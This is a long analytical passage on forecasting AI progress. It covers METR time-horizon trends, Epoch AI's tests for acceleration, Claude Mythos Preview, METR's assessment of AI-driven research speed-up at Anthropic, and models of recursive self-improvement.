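Growth since 2023 looked faster on the enlarged suite, although most of the models were the same. On the original tasks, the horizon went from 5.4 minutes for the GPT-4 of March 2023 to 138 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025, a doubling about every 6.2 months. On the enlarged suite, the same two models had horizons of 3.5 and 214 minutes, a doubling about every 4.9 months. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

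In their update of November 2026, which added new and much longer tasks, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months (about 110 days), or tenfold growth a year. This is longer than January's 89 days, though both are much shorter than seven months. January's change of tasks alone moved the figure for models since 2023 by a fifth, so a gap of this size between two sets of tasks is weak evidence of a slowdown.

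Whether a model counts as a jump depends on which of these rates a forecaster uses. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes on the enlarged suite. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Opus 4.6 was less than a month early if horizons double every 89 days, and about five months early if they double every 196 days. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, more than three and a half doublings, so even the five-month lead is well within the measurement error.

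### How well the trend stands up to checks

METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as exact, even though some people failed, some tasks had very few successful attempts, and some times are experts' guesses. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried these uncertainties through to the final estimates. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

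These results are compatible because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Such an error mainly affects the dates when AI is forecast to reach a given horizon. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, those dates could be more than four months too early or too late.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend line. METR may have introduced such an error by assigning stronger people to harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test this. If it did, ordinary professionals would have needed longer on the hard tasks than the recorded times suggest. For example, if the correct times were twice the recorded ones for the longest tasks but the same for the shortest, a measured 64-fold rise in the horizon would really have been 128-fold. That is seven doublings instead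 of six, so the true doubling time would be a seventh shorter than the measured one.

The choice of statistical model can also slightly change the trend's slope. 4o4 AI's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* describes a METR correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, which matters little to a trend that covers many doublings.

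Nguyen and Fithian found that multiplying the time horizon by a given factor is not always equally hard, but they don't dispute the exponential trend. Their estimates differ most from METR's for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some fall outside METR's 95% intervals. They also estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, those estimates almost matched METR's published points. So METR's chart may show accurately how ability has grown even where it is a poor guide to the length of task an AI can handle.

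*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) suggests a reason for the steady doubling. If one wrong step ruins a task, as in the earlier 100-step example, the horizon doubles each time the error rate per step halves. Errors typically fall as a power of training compute, so if compute grows exponentially, the horizon does too. If compute doubles every six months and errors are proportional to compute to the power −*a*, the horizon doubles every 6/*a* months. A seven-month doubling requires an *a* of about 0.86, and a 3.6-month doubling requires about 1.7. If compute kept growing at its old pace, something else, such as a better training method, must have made errors fall almost twice as fast.

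This model is probably too simple, because AI failures don't look like independent errors. If attempts were independent and METR's fitted success probabilities were right, an AI's repeated attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happened 83% of the time. An AI often seems either to have the abilities a task needs or to lack them, in which case reducing its random errors would not help with the tasks it always fails.

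### Eight curves and four metrics

A forecaster who looks at a chart and sees it bend upward may be fooled by a few lucky points. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tests for this on four metrics:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, from the January suite
- an index of mathematical ability, which combines questions from several contests and benchmarks
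- an index based on WeirdML V2, a test of machine learning in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each metric.

| Curve | What it assumes about the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| Straight line | It stays the same |
| Reasoning split | Reasoning models and other models each follow their own straight line |
| Piecewise line | It may change once, at a date chosen to fit the data |
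| Log-augmented line | It rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | It rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | It rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | It rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola | It rises without limit as a fixed date approaches |

A curve with more parameters can nearly always be made to fit past data closely, so Epoch AI judged the curves by hindcasting, as Nagy and colleagues did with cost trends. This meant fitting each curve to earlier data and checking its forecasts against later data. For the ECI, Epoch AI started with data up to June 2024 and repeated the test after adding each later observation. It tested forecasts of several lengths up to a year, with six months chosen beforehand as the main length.

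More frequent releases can look like faster progress, so Epoch AI also prepared each dataset in four ways, one of which fills in values for the days between releases. Its main conclusions held in all four. To test the rankings, it repeated the comparison with single data points or short stretches of data removed. The set of best performers included any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns.

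Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023, and fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models forecast them best overall. Reasoning models started higher than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth metric, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best.

Epoch AI warns that "reasoning" is a loose label for several changes that arrived within a few months of each other. Companies began using more computing power when running models, relied more on reinforcement learning (training on scored attempts at tasks), and had models write out their reasoning before answering. The test can't separate the effects of these changes.

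It also can't show how the pace will change, because several of the other accelerating curves forecast nearly as well. Suppose the horizon's doubling time has halved from 7 months to 3.5 over two years. If it stays at 3.5 months, the horizon will grow about 120-fold in the next two years. If the pace keeps rising by the same amount each year, as in the quadratic, the horizon will grow about 380-fold. If the pace doubles again, as in the exponential, it will grow about 950-fold. These forecasts span a factor of eight, and the hyperbola could go higher still.

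### Does the acceleration count against extrapolation?

Recent results count against extending the oldest trend line without updating it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 60 minutes on the enlarged suite in February 2025. At one doubling every 196 days, the best model a year later should have had a horizon of about 3.6 hours, but Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours, 3.3 times the forecast.

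Errors of this size are normal for a metric that grows this fast, if it behaves like technologies in general. Farmer and Lafond's fit gives a *K* of about 1 for a quantity that doubles every 196 days. With six years of data and independent shocks, a one-year forecast would typically be off by a factor of about 3. This extends their formula to an unusually fast metric, but it suggests that extrapolation did roughly as well as it usually does and that the mistake was to expect precision.

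Reasoning models brought both a jump in level and a change in slope. The jump was small by historical standards. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the roughly tenfold gain from early reasoning models equals about 11 months of progress, far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The change in slope has mattered more. Jumps in Grace's historical trends often came with a change in slope too.

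The test also overstates how useful the reasoning split would have been to forecasters at the time. Epoch AI designed that curve in 2026, already knowing that reasoning models had done well. OpenAI showed its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, so a forecaster in June 2024 had none to fit a second line to. The result supports watching for new methods and refitting the trend soon after one arrives, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the break by studying the curve.

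WeirdML is the most informative of the four metrics for understanding why progress sped up. The metrics that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and AI companies have worked hard to improve their models. WeirdML also involves programming, but Epoch AI suggests that companies have not been training models for its tight limits on attempts and tools. If so, effort drives these trends, as the argument for extrapolation assumes, but the acceleration comes from training particular skills and may not extend to others. The comparison is weak, though, because the WeirdML series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in its trend would be hard to detect.

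### Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest candidate for a jump since then is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and did not release to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a "striking leap" in the model's scores on many benchmarks.

Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the ECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the system card, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores can't be compared directly with public ECI scores, because few results link the internal benchmarks to the external ones. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes its score less certain.

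To look for acceleration, Anthropic chooses an earlier model as a breakpoint, fits one straight line before it and another after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. The essay *Over eight months of progress in two* gives the results:

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

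The ratio more than doubles when the breakpoint moves forward by one model. With the later breakpoint, the second line covers only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so a single high score looks like a very steep slope. The essay's estimate, made by eye from Anthropic's chart, is a gain of about 8 points over those two months, or 48 points a year. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the same gain would have worked out at 24 points a year.

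A gain of eight points would have taken about six months at the earlier pace, so Mythos Preview came about four months early. If the gain was instead about 11 points, as the slope of 67.4 implies, the model would have come six or seven months early.

Nine days later Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which was back on the trend line from before Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview therefore looks more like a one-off jump than the start of a new slope, but the two models may not be comparable. According to leaked information cited in the essay, Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of models larger than the Opus ones. Anthropic would also have had little time to use Mythos Preview in developing Opus 4.7.

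The cause of the jump is uncertain. Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to human research and says the AI models available at the time gave no significant help, but it has kept the details secret. Greenblatt speculated that Anthropic had scaled up or improved pretraining, using roughly 10²⁷ operations in total. That would be about on trend for the industry's largest models, though perhaps above trend for Anthropic. If unusually heavy spending on one model produced the jump, Anthropic's later models could improve at the old pace.

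### How early was it?

Outsiders who used other benchmarks got very different results. *How good is Mythos?* uses only public data to compare Mythos Preview with publicly released models. On cybersecurity tests, it finds that Mythos Preview is about on trend or a few weeks ahead, and essentially tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, which mostly measure how well an AI can build working attacks on software. It puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead.

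| Measure | How far ahead of trend Mythos Preview was |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal index | About 4 to 7 months |
| High-quality public benchmarks, on average | 1 to 2 months |
| SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark | About 3 months |
| Public cybersecurity tests, in *How good is Mythos?* | A few weeks at most |
| Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | About 7 months |

The disagreement over cybersecurity may come partly from there being two versions of Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI mentions as a clue. The choice of tests could also matter, since a model can be far better at building attacks and only slightly better at related skills. The gap between Anthropic's index and the public benchmarks may exist because Anthropic optimises its models more heavily for its own tests.

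METR's time horizon could not settle the matter that spring because its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Estimates based on other metrics varied widely. *Over eight months of progress in two* equates the jump to nearly three doublings of Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon, which gives 87 hours. Epoch AI's original rule of 5 ECI points per doubling would give only about 36 hours for an 8-point gain, if it applies to Anthropic's index.

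The essay also calculates that if the horizon kept doubling every month, AIs would have even odds of completing tasks of more than 11,000 hours, or over five years of full-time work, by the end of 2026. Its author thought this unlikely and considered Mythos Preview an outlier. The 3.6-month doubling time in November supports this view. Anthropic's progress still seems to have stayed faster than before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR later judged it to be about twice its earlier pace, which is close to the ratio of 1.86 and much lower than 4.28.

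### How some forecasts turned out

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In early 2025 Greenblatt saw a reasonable case for a burst of progress that year, especially on programming tasks that are easy to check. Companies were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning and training much larger models, and he thought that if this went well, the 50% horizon might reach eight hours by August.

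GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than the long-run average, with no very large jumps. Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes in February at the 2024 rate would have given about 1 hour 44 minutes, too low by a factor of 1.3. The eight-hour scenario was too high by a factor of 3.5, though Opus 4.6 passed eight hours only six months later.

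Cotra made the opposite mistake. On 14 January 2026 she forecast that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. At the time, Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and she raised this a little in case the recent speed-up was real.

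Three weeks later, Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra's median would then be right only if the horizon doubled just once in the remaining eleven months. Reaching 40 hours would require a doubling about every six months, close to the old long-run rate. At the 3.6-month doubling time METR estimated in November, the horizon would grow from 12 hours in February to about 96 hours by the end of December. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5.3 hours, the bottom of its confidence interval, the same rate would give 42 hours. By early March, Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours.

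She gave the long-run trend too much weight. Time horizons on METR's original suite had already been doubling every 109 days since 2024, and extending that trend from Opus 4.5 would have given about 60 hours by the end of 2026. But she had reason to be careful, because the recent rate was based on few models and a short series can easily show a burst of progress that soon ends.

In a third forecast, from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the burst would end and doubling times would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable fraction of compute spending. To illustrate the reasoning with made-up numbers, suppose a company's total training compute grows fourfold a year. If reinforcement learning goes from 1% of the total to 10% in one year, its compute grows 40-fold. If it starts the year at 50%, its compute can grow at most eightfold,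 which would use the entire budget, and after that it can grow no faster than the total.

November's figure doesn't show the predicted return to slower doubling, but the forecast covers another year. The reasoning behind it is sound, but it assumes that no other new method takes over when reinforcement learning slows down. An AI that speeds up research could also offset the slowdown.

These cases are too few to rank forecasting methods, but in both 2025 and 2026, extrapolating from the most recent year or two of data gave more accurate forecasts than expecting a burst or extending the trend since 2019.

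### Long tasks and tasks that need judgment

The trend is least certain for the long tasks that the best models can now do. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite and estimated the rest. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the original suite had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the best models of the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's time horizon significantly. Most of those 14 tasks were cybersecurity contests and machine learning problems. OpenAI has openly aimed to improve such skills in its Codex programming models, so a company could quickly raise its models' measured time horizons without similar gains in other skills.

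Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for using contrived tasks and for timing a small, biased sample of people. The sampling problem mostly affects the level of the horizons, and ErnestScribbler's results suggest that it affects the doubling time much less. The criticism of contrived tasks is harder to answer, because real work could follow a different trend altogether. The time a task takes humans also isn't always a good guide to how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work in which human time predicted AI success poorly on video understanding and on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. They add that the relationship found so far isn't guaranteed to hold for tasks longer than those already tested.

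Tasks that need judgment show the problem most clearly. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer quickly, so it is difficult to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success may take months to recognise. METR's November update included some work of this kind. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results cover two tasks at one point in time, so they show how well models performed then but not whether they are improving.

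Epoch AI found a similar gap on real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on these tasks, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the gap is very large and growing. He compares time horizons projected from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. At 80% success, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The projections are uncertain because they convert ECI scores into time horizons instead of measuring the horizons directly. The companies' tasks also differ from METR's, and not only in realism.

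A constant gap of 33 times is about five doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach a given horizon on real work only about a year and a half after reaching it on the benchmark. If the gap is widening, the horizon on real work is growing more slowly than on the benchmark, and the delay gets longer every year. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extension of METR's chart would predict. These data cover only four months at one company, but they are closer to a practical metric than any of the benchmarks.

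## What happens to the trend when AI does the research

AI that helps with AI research can make a straight-line forecast fail without a sudden jump, because each new model slightly speeds up work on the next one.

Suppose a metric's first doubling takes 8 months, and each later doubling takes 10% more time than the one before, the same time, or 10% less.

| Each doubling takes | 5 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
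|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 49 months | 127 months | 458 months |
| The same time | 40 months | 80 months | 160 months |
| 10% less than the last | 33 months | 52 months | 70 months |

In the last row, a forecaster who expects each doubling to take as long as the previous one is always off by less than a month. A forecaster who keeps the original slope expects the twentieth doubling after more than 13 years, but it happens in under six. The speedup is hard to notice early on, because after nearly three years the original forecast is only about seven months too slow. If the pattern never ended, the metric would become infinite after 80 months, so something would have to stop it before then.

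### When feedback speeds growth up

Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI does more research, and more research produces better algorithms. Whether this loop speeds up depends on whether AI adds to research faster than the remaining ideas get harder. In Jones's equation, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, *A*, rises with research effort to the power λ and falls with *A* to the power β. Suppose a company stops hiring people and buying chips, and better AI alone makes research effort grow in proportion to *A* to the power φ. Then:

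growth rate of *A* = constant × *A* to the power (λφ − β)

Growth speeds up by itself if λφ is larger than β, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls self-sustaining acceleration. Growth holds steady if the two are equal and fades if λφ is smaller. Even when growth fades, progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If the return to research (λ/β) is one, each doubling of *A* has to at least double research effort to keep growth from fading. If the return is two, 41% more effort is enough.

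Research effort combines labour, from people or AI, with the compute companies use for experiments. AI can supply labour, but it can't supply chips in the short run. If the two inputs matter equally, research effort is the square root of their product, so doubling the effort without more chips takes four times the labour. The exponents in the equation can also change over time. Growth might speed up for a while and then fade because of shortages of training data, chips or people to do the tasks AI can't.

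*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, much like the number of new fissions each fission causes in a reactor. Above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of models, and below 1 its effect dies away. A company can pass 1 before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress can also be rapid below 1, for example because the researchers are unusually productive. A measured doubling of the pace therefore doesn't show whether a company has passed 1.

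Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model was an early attempt to quantify the whole feedback loop. It tracked the period between AI that could readily do 20% of people's cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. The share rose smoothly with effective compute, with no built-in discontinuity, but change could still be very fast. In one run from 2023, AI did 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, with runaway progress in mid-2028.

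Simple arithmetic explains much of this. If AI takes over a share *s* of the research work at negligible cost, and people spend all their time on the rest, then:

speed-up of labour = 1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

The speed-up is 1.04 when AI does 4% of the work, about 1.5 at 32%, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. The share can therefore climb at a constant rate while the speed-up stays modest for years and then rises sharply. The last few tasks matter so much because any task that AI can't do at all limits the whole process.

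### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence of such a loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

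METR concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic has probably been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
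| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The main estimate implies that one year produced roughly two years' worth of progress at the earlier pace. METR offers two explanations for why the figure across all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR adds that Anthropic's benchmarks are becoming too easy for its models.

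METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, that estimate implies that Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, but thinks factors other than AI probably played a part in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic described early signs of such contributions.

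Readers can't check the central conclusions, because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also describes much of the redacted evidence as open to several interpretations, so an outsider can't infer from its existence which way to adjust the estimate.

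Anthropic's own statements were close to METR's figure. In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

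The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has plausibly doubled progress. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What unreleased models add

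The data from public models alone could also be explained by a one-time jump in Anthropic's progress at Mythos Preview, followed by a return to the old pace. Suppose the index had been rising by 15 points a year. After six months, a one-time jump of 6 points would leave the index 13.5 points higher, while a doubled slope would leave it 15 points higher. After a year, the gains would be 21 and 30 points, which are much easier to tell apart.

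Unreleased models supply those later points before the public sees them. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, describes how AI companies often use new models for their own research before release. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models in METR's data rule out the single-step explanation. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9 times.

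The comparison is fair only if METR dated old and new models in the same way. Dating older models by their public release and newer ones by an earlier internal date would make the recent slope look too steep. At 15 points a year, a two-month difference in dating moves a model 2.5 points relative to the trend. Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to check whether the dating was consistent.

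A general index can also miss gains in the skills that matter most for the loop. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August document, describes an unreleased "Model 2" that was 1.5 points ahead on the index, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well models can replace Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. A company could therefore get much more help with research from a model that barely shifts the trend.

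### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up research labour by much more than a factor of two. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

| What has to speed up | By how much |
|---|---|
| Overall progress | 2 times |
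| Algorithmic progress | 2 to 3 times |
| Research labour, at the start | 4 to 9 times |
| Research labour now, after months at the faster pace | About 10 times |

Her calculation begins with effective compute, the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Since training compute is growing no faster than before, algorithms have to supply all the extra growth:

speed-up of algorithms = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1) ÷ algorithms' share of progress

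Algorithms' share of AI progress is measured in logarithms. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, algorithms supply 44% of progress. Doubling the overall rate of progress without faster compute growth then requires algorithmic progress to be about 3.3 times as fast. If algorithms supply two-thirds of progress, 2.5 times as fast is enough. Cotra considers a factor of 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the overall speed-up and AI's contribution to it are both uncertain.

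Next, she assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally for finding better algorithms. If experiment compute stays on its old path, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up 4 to 9 times to make algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times faster.

Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the required speed-up keeps growing. Cotra acknowledges that her estimate of about 10 today is very rough. Jones's equation suggests how quickly the requirement could rise. If λ and β both equal 1, and algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast as their old rate of threefold a year, this takes 6.25 times the labour at the start, about 14 times after three months and about 32 times after six. Either the fast pace is quite recent, or ideas get harder to find more slowly than this version of the equation assumes, or labour has sped up by even more than ten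 times.

Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. She stresses that this is different from giving each researcher nine colleagues, because ten people rarely do ten times the work of one. Anthropic probably could not have achieved such a speed-up by hiring, however many people it added.

### What staff reported, and what forecasters expected

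Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put the benefit of internal models at about 12x, which fits Cotra's estimate well. Earlier figures were much lower. A thread that wunan quoted on LessWrong in early 2026 gives a median of 2x and a mean of over 3x for heavy users of the company's models. In April the figure for Mythos Preview was 4x. Greenblatt responded with an essay saying he would radically shorten his timelines if the 4x figure were true.

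According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress that year by a far more modest 1.15 to 1.3 times. *My picture of the present in AI* explains why a large gain in engineering might speed up overall progress by only about 1.2 times. Engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to algorithmic progress, and algorithms supply perhaps 60% or 80% of all progress.

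These estimates describe different quantities, so they need converting before anyone can compare them. Greenblatt has used a model in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. With compute on its old path and algorithms supplying 70% of progress:

overall speed-up = 1 + 0.7 × (labour speed-up to the power 0.55 − 1)

| Estimate | Speed-up of labour | Overall speed-up at first |
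|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 | 1.4 to 1.9 (implied) | 1.15 to 1.3 |
| Anthropic staff, early 2026 (median) | 2 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Cotra, November 2026 | 10 | 2.8 |
| Anthropic staff, autumn 2026 | 12 | 3.0 |

The last column leaves out the fact that new ideas get harder to find, so it gives 2.8 for Cotra's tenfold figure instead of 2. Even so, if April's fourfold figure had applied to all research labour, progress should already have been nearly twice as fast as before. But Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research.

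The most likely explanation is that people overestimate how much AI helps them, or report the gain on tasks that suit AI. Critics in the LessWrong thread cited an earlier METR study in which people overestimated how much AI sped up their own work. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing and partly because such questions are hard to answer accurately. The agreement between Cotra's 10 and the staff's 12 is therefore weaker support than it looks. METR's benchmark evidence is better and suggests that Greenblatt's forecast was too low, unless the true figure is at the very bottom of METR's range.

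### Will the speed-up keep growing?

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, within a year. Progress would stay fast only if the help from AI kept growing. Suppose AI multiplied research labour by ten and the benefit then stopped growing. With equal weight on labour and compute, research effort would be 3.2 times what it would have been without AI's help. Research effort normally triples each year, so algorithms would end up only about a year ahead. This holds whatever the return to research, because the return affects ordinary progress and the extra progress equally.

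*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra ECI point makes research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and this figure has been rising.

METR's later findings need not change the verdict. Two years of Anthropic's earlier progress is about 30 points on its index. Over 30 points, productivity gains of 9% a point compound to 13-fold, and gains of 15% a point compound to 66-fold. A tenfold speed-up of labour is therefore in line with the lower figure, if Anthropic's points are about the same size as Epoch AI's. So Cotra could be right about the present even if the loop isn't strong enough to sustain itself. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule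 out a rapid and lengthy acceleration.

History gives some reason to doubt that progress would accelerate sharply once AI does the research. AI Impacts argues that feedback loops are common but rarely become fast enough, or last long enough, to dominate. Most technologies help improve themselves in some way, as when engineers use computers to design chips. Yet progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has needed ever more research effort. This history is a fair starting point, but it would count for much less if AI came close to doing most of the research itself, which no product in those industries could do.

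In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) examines each link in the loop. He now thinks that gains in capability produce much more research labour than he had believed. He only slightly raised his estimates of how much extra labour increases total research effort and how much that effort increases capability. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the recent speed-up needs another explanation, such as hiring, more compute for experiments, or research having become easier than expected, though the last of these would also strengthen the loop. Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but that it "could still go either way".

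### Compute and the limits of checking

Compute used for experiments could explain a good part of the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also use compute to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers get more done has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. Accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

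Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute show why. Suppose algorithmic progress has become 2.5 times as fast. If experiment compute stayed on its old path, labour had to speed up by a factor of 5.3. If both inputs rose together, each had to rise by a factor of only 2.5, and labour accounted for 55% of the acceleration on a log scale. METR thinks AI caused only about 80% of the acceleration, so in this second case AI's direct share could be around 55% of 80%, or 44%.

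AI might still deserve some credit for the extra compute, because it made the compute worth buying. But the distinction matters for a forecast because AI labour can grow as fast as models improve, while experiment compute depends on money, factories and electricity. If the extra compute caused much of the acceleration, the acceleration will slow when companies can no longer add chips at the higher rate. Davidson thinks METR's findings count against the extreme view that more research labour barely helps without faster growth in compute. The findings are not a test of the milder view that compute caps progress at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but was not confident about this, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

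The loop may also be much stronger for some skills than for others. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automated AI research will not quickly produce an AI that is superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI becomes good at what it can practise.
2. For most work outside programming, companies have plenty of text about the task but few records of people doing it.
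3. Better algorithms can't make up for data that doesn't exist.
4. Simulations don't solve the problem, because researchers who don't yet understand a task can't judge whether an AI has done it well.
5. Companies can therefore get most of the necessary feedback only by putting AI to work in the real economy, which takes time.

On SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. An isolated group of AI researchers could raise automatically graded scores for months while real usefulness rose much less.

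The third and fourth steps are the most doubtful. People learn many unfamiliar jobs with little practice, and an AI that learned equally well would need far less data than current models do. Reed replies that researchers would need a wide range of real problems to develop such a learning method, but nobody knows how wide. The argument is also about broad ability, so progress in the narrower skills that AI research uses could still be very fast.

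Some AI research is hard to check, though, such as choosing which direction to pursue. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, points out that coding takes up less of researchers' time as AI takes it over, and that automation of the remaining work could lag by many years. If AI does 90% of the work but cannot do the last 10%, labour speeds up at most tenfold.

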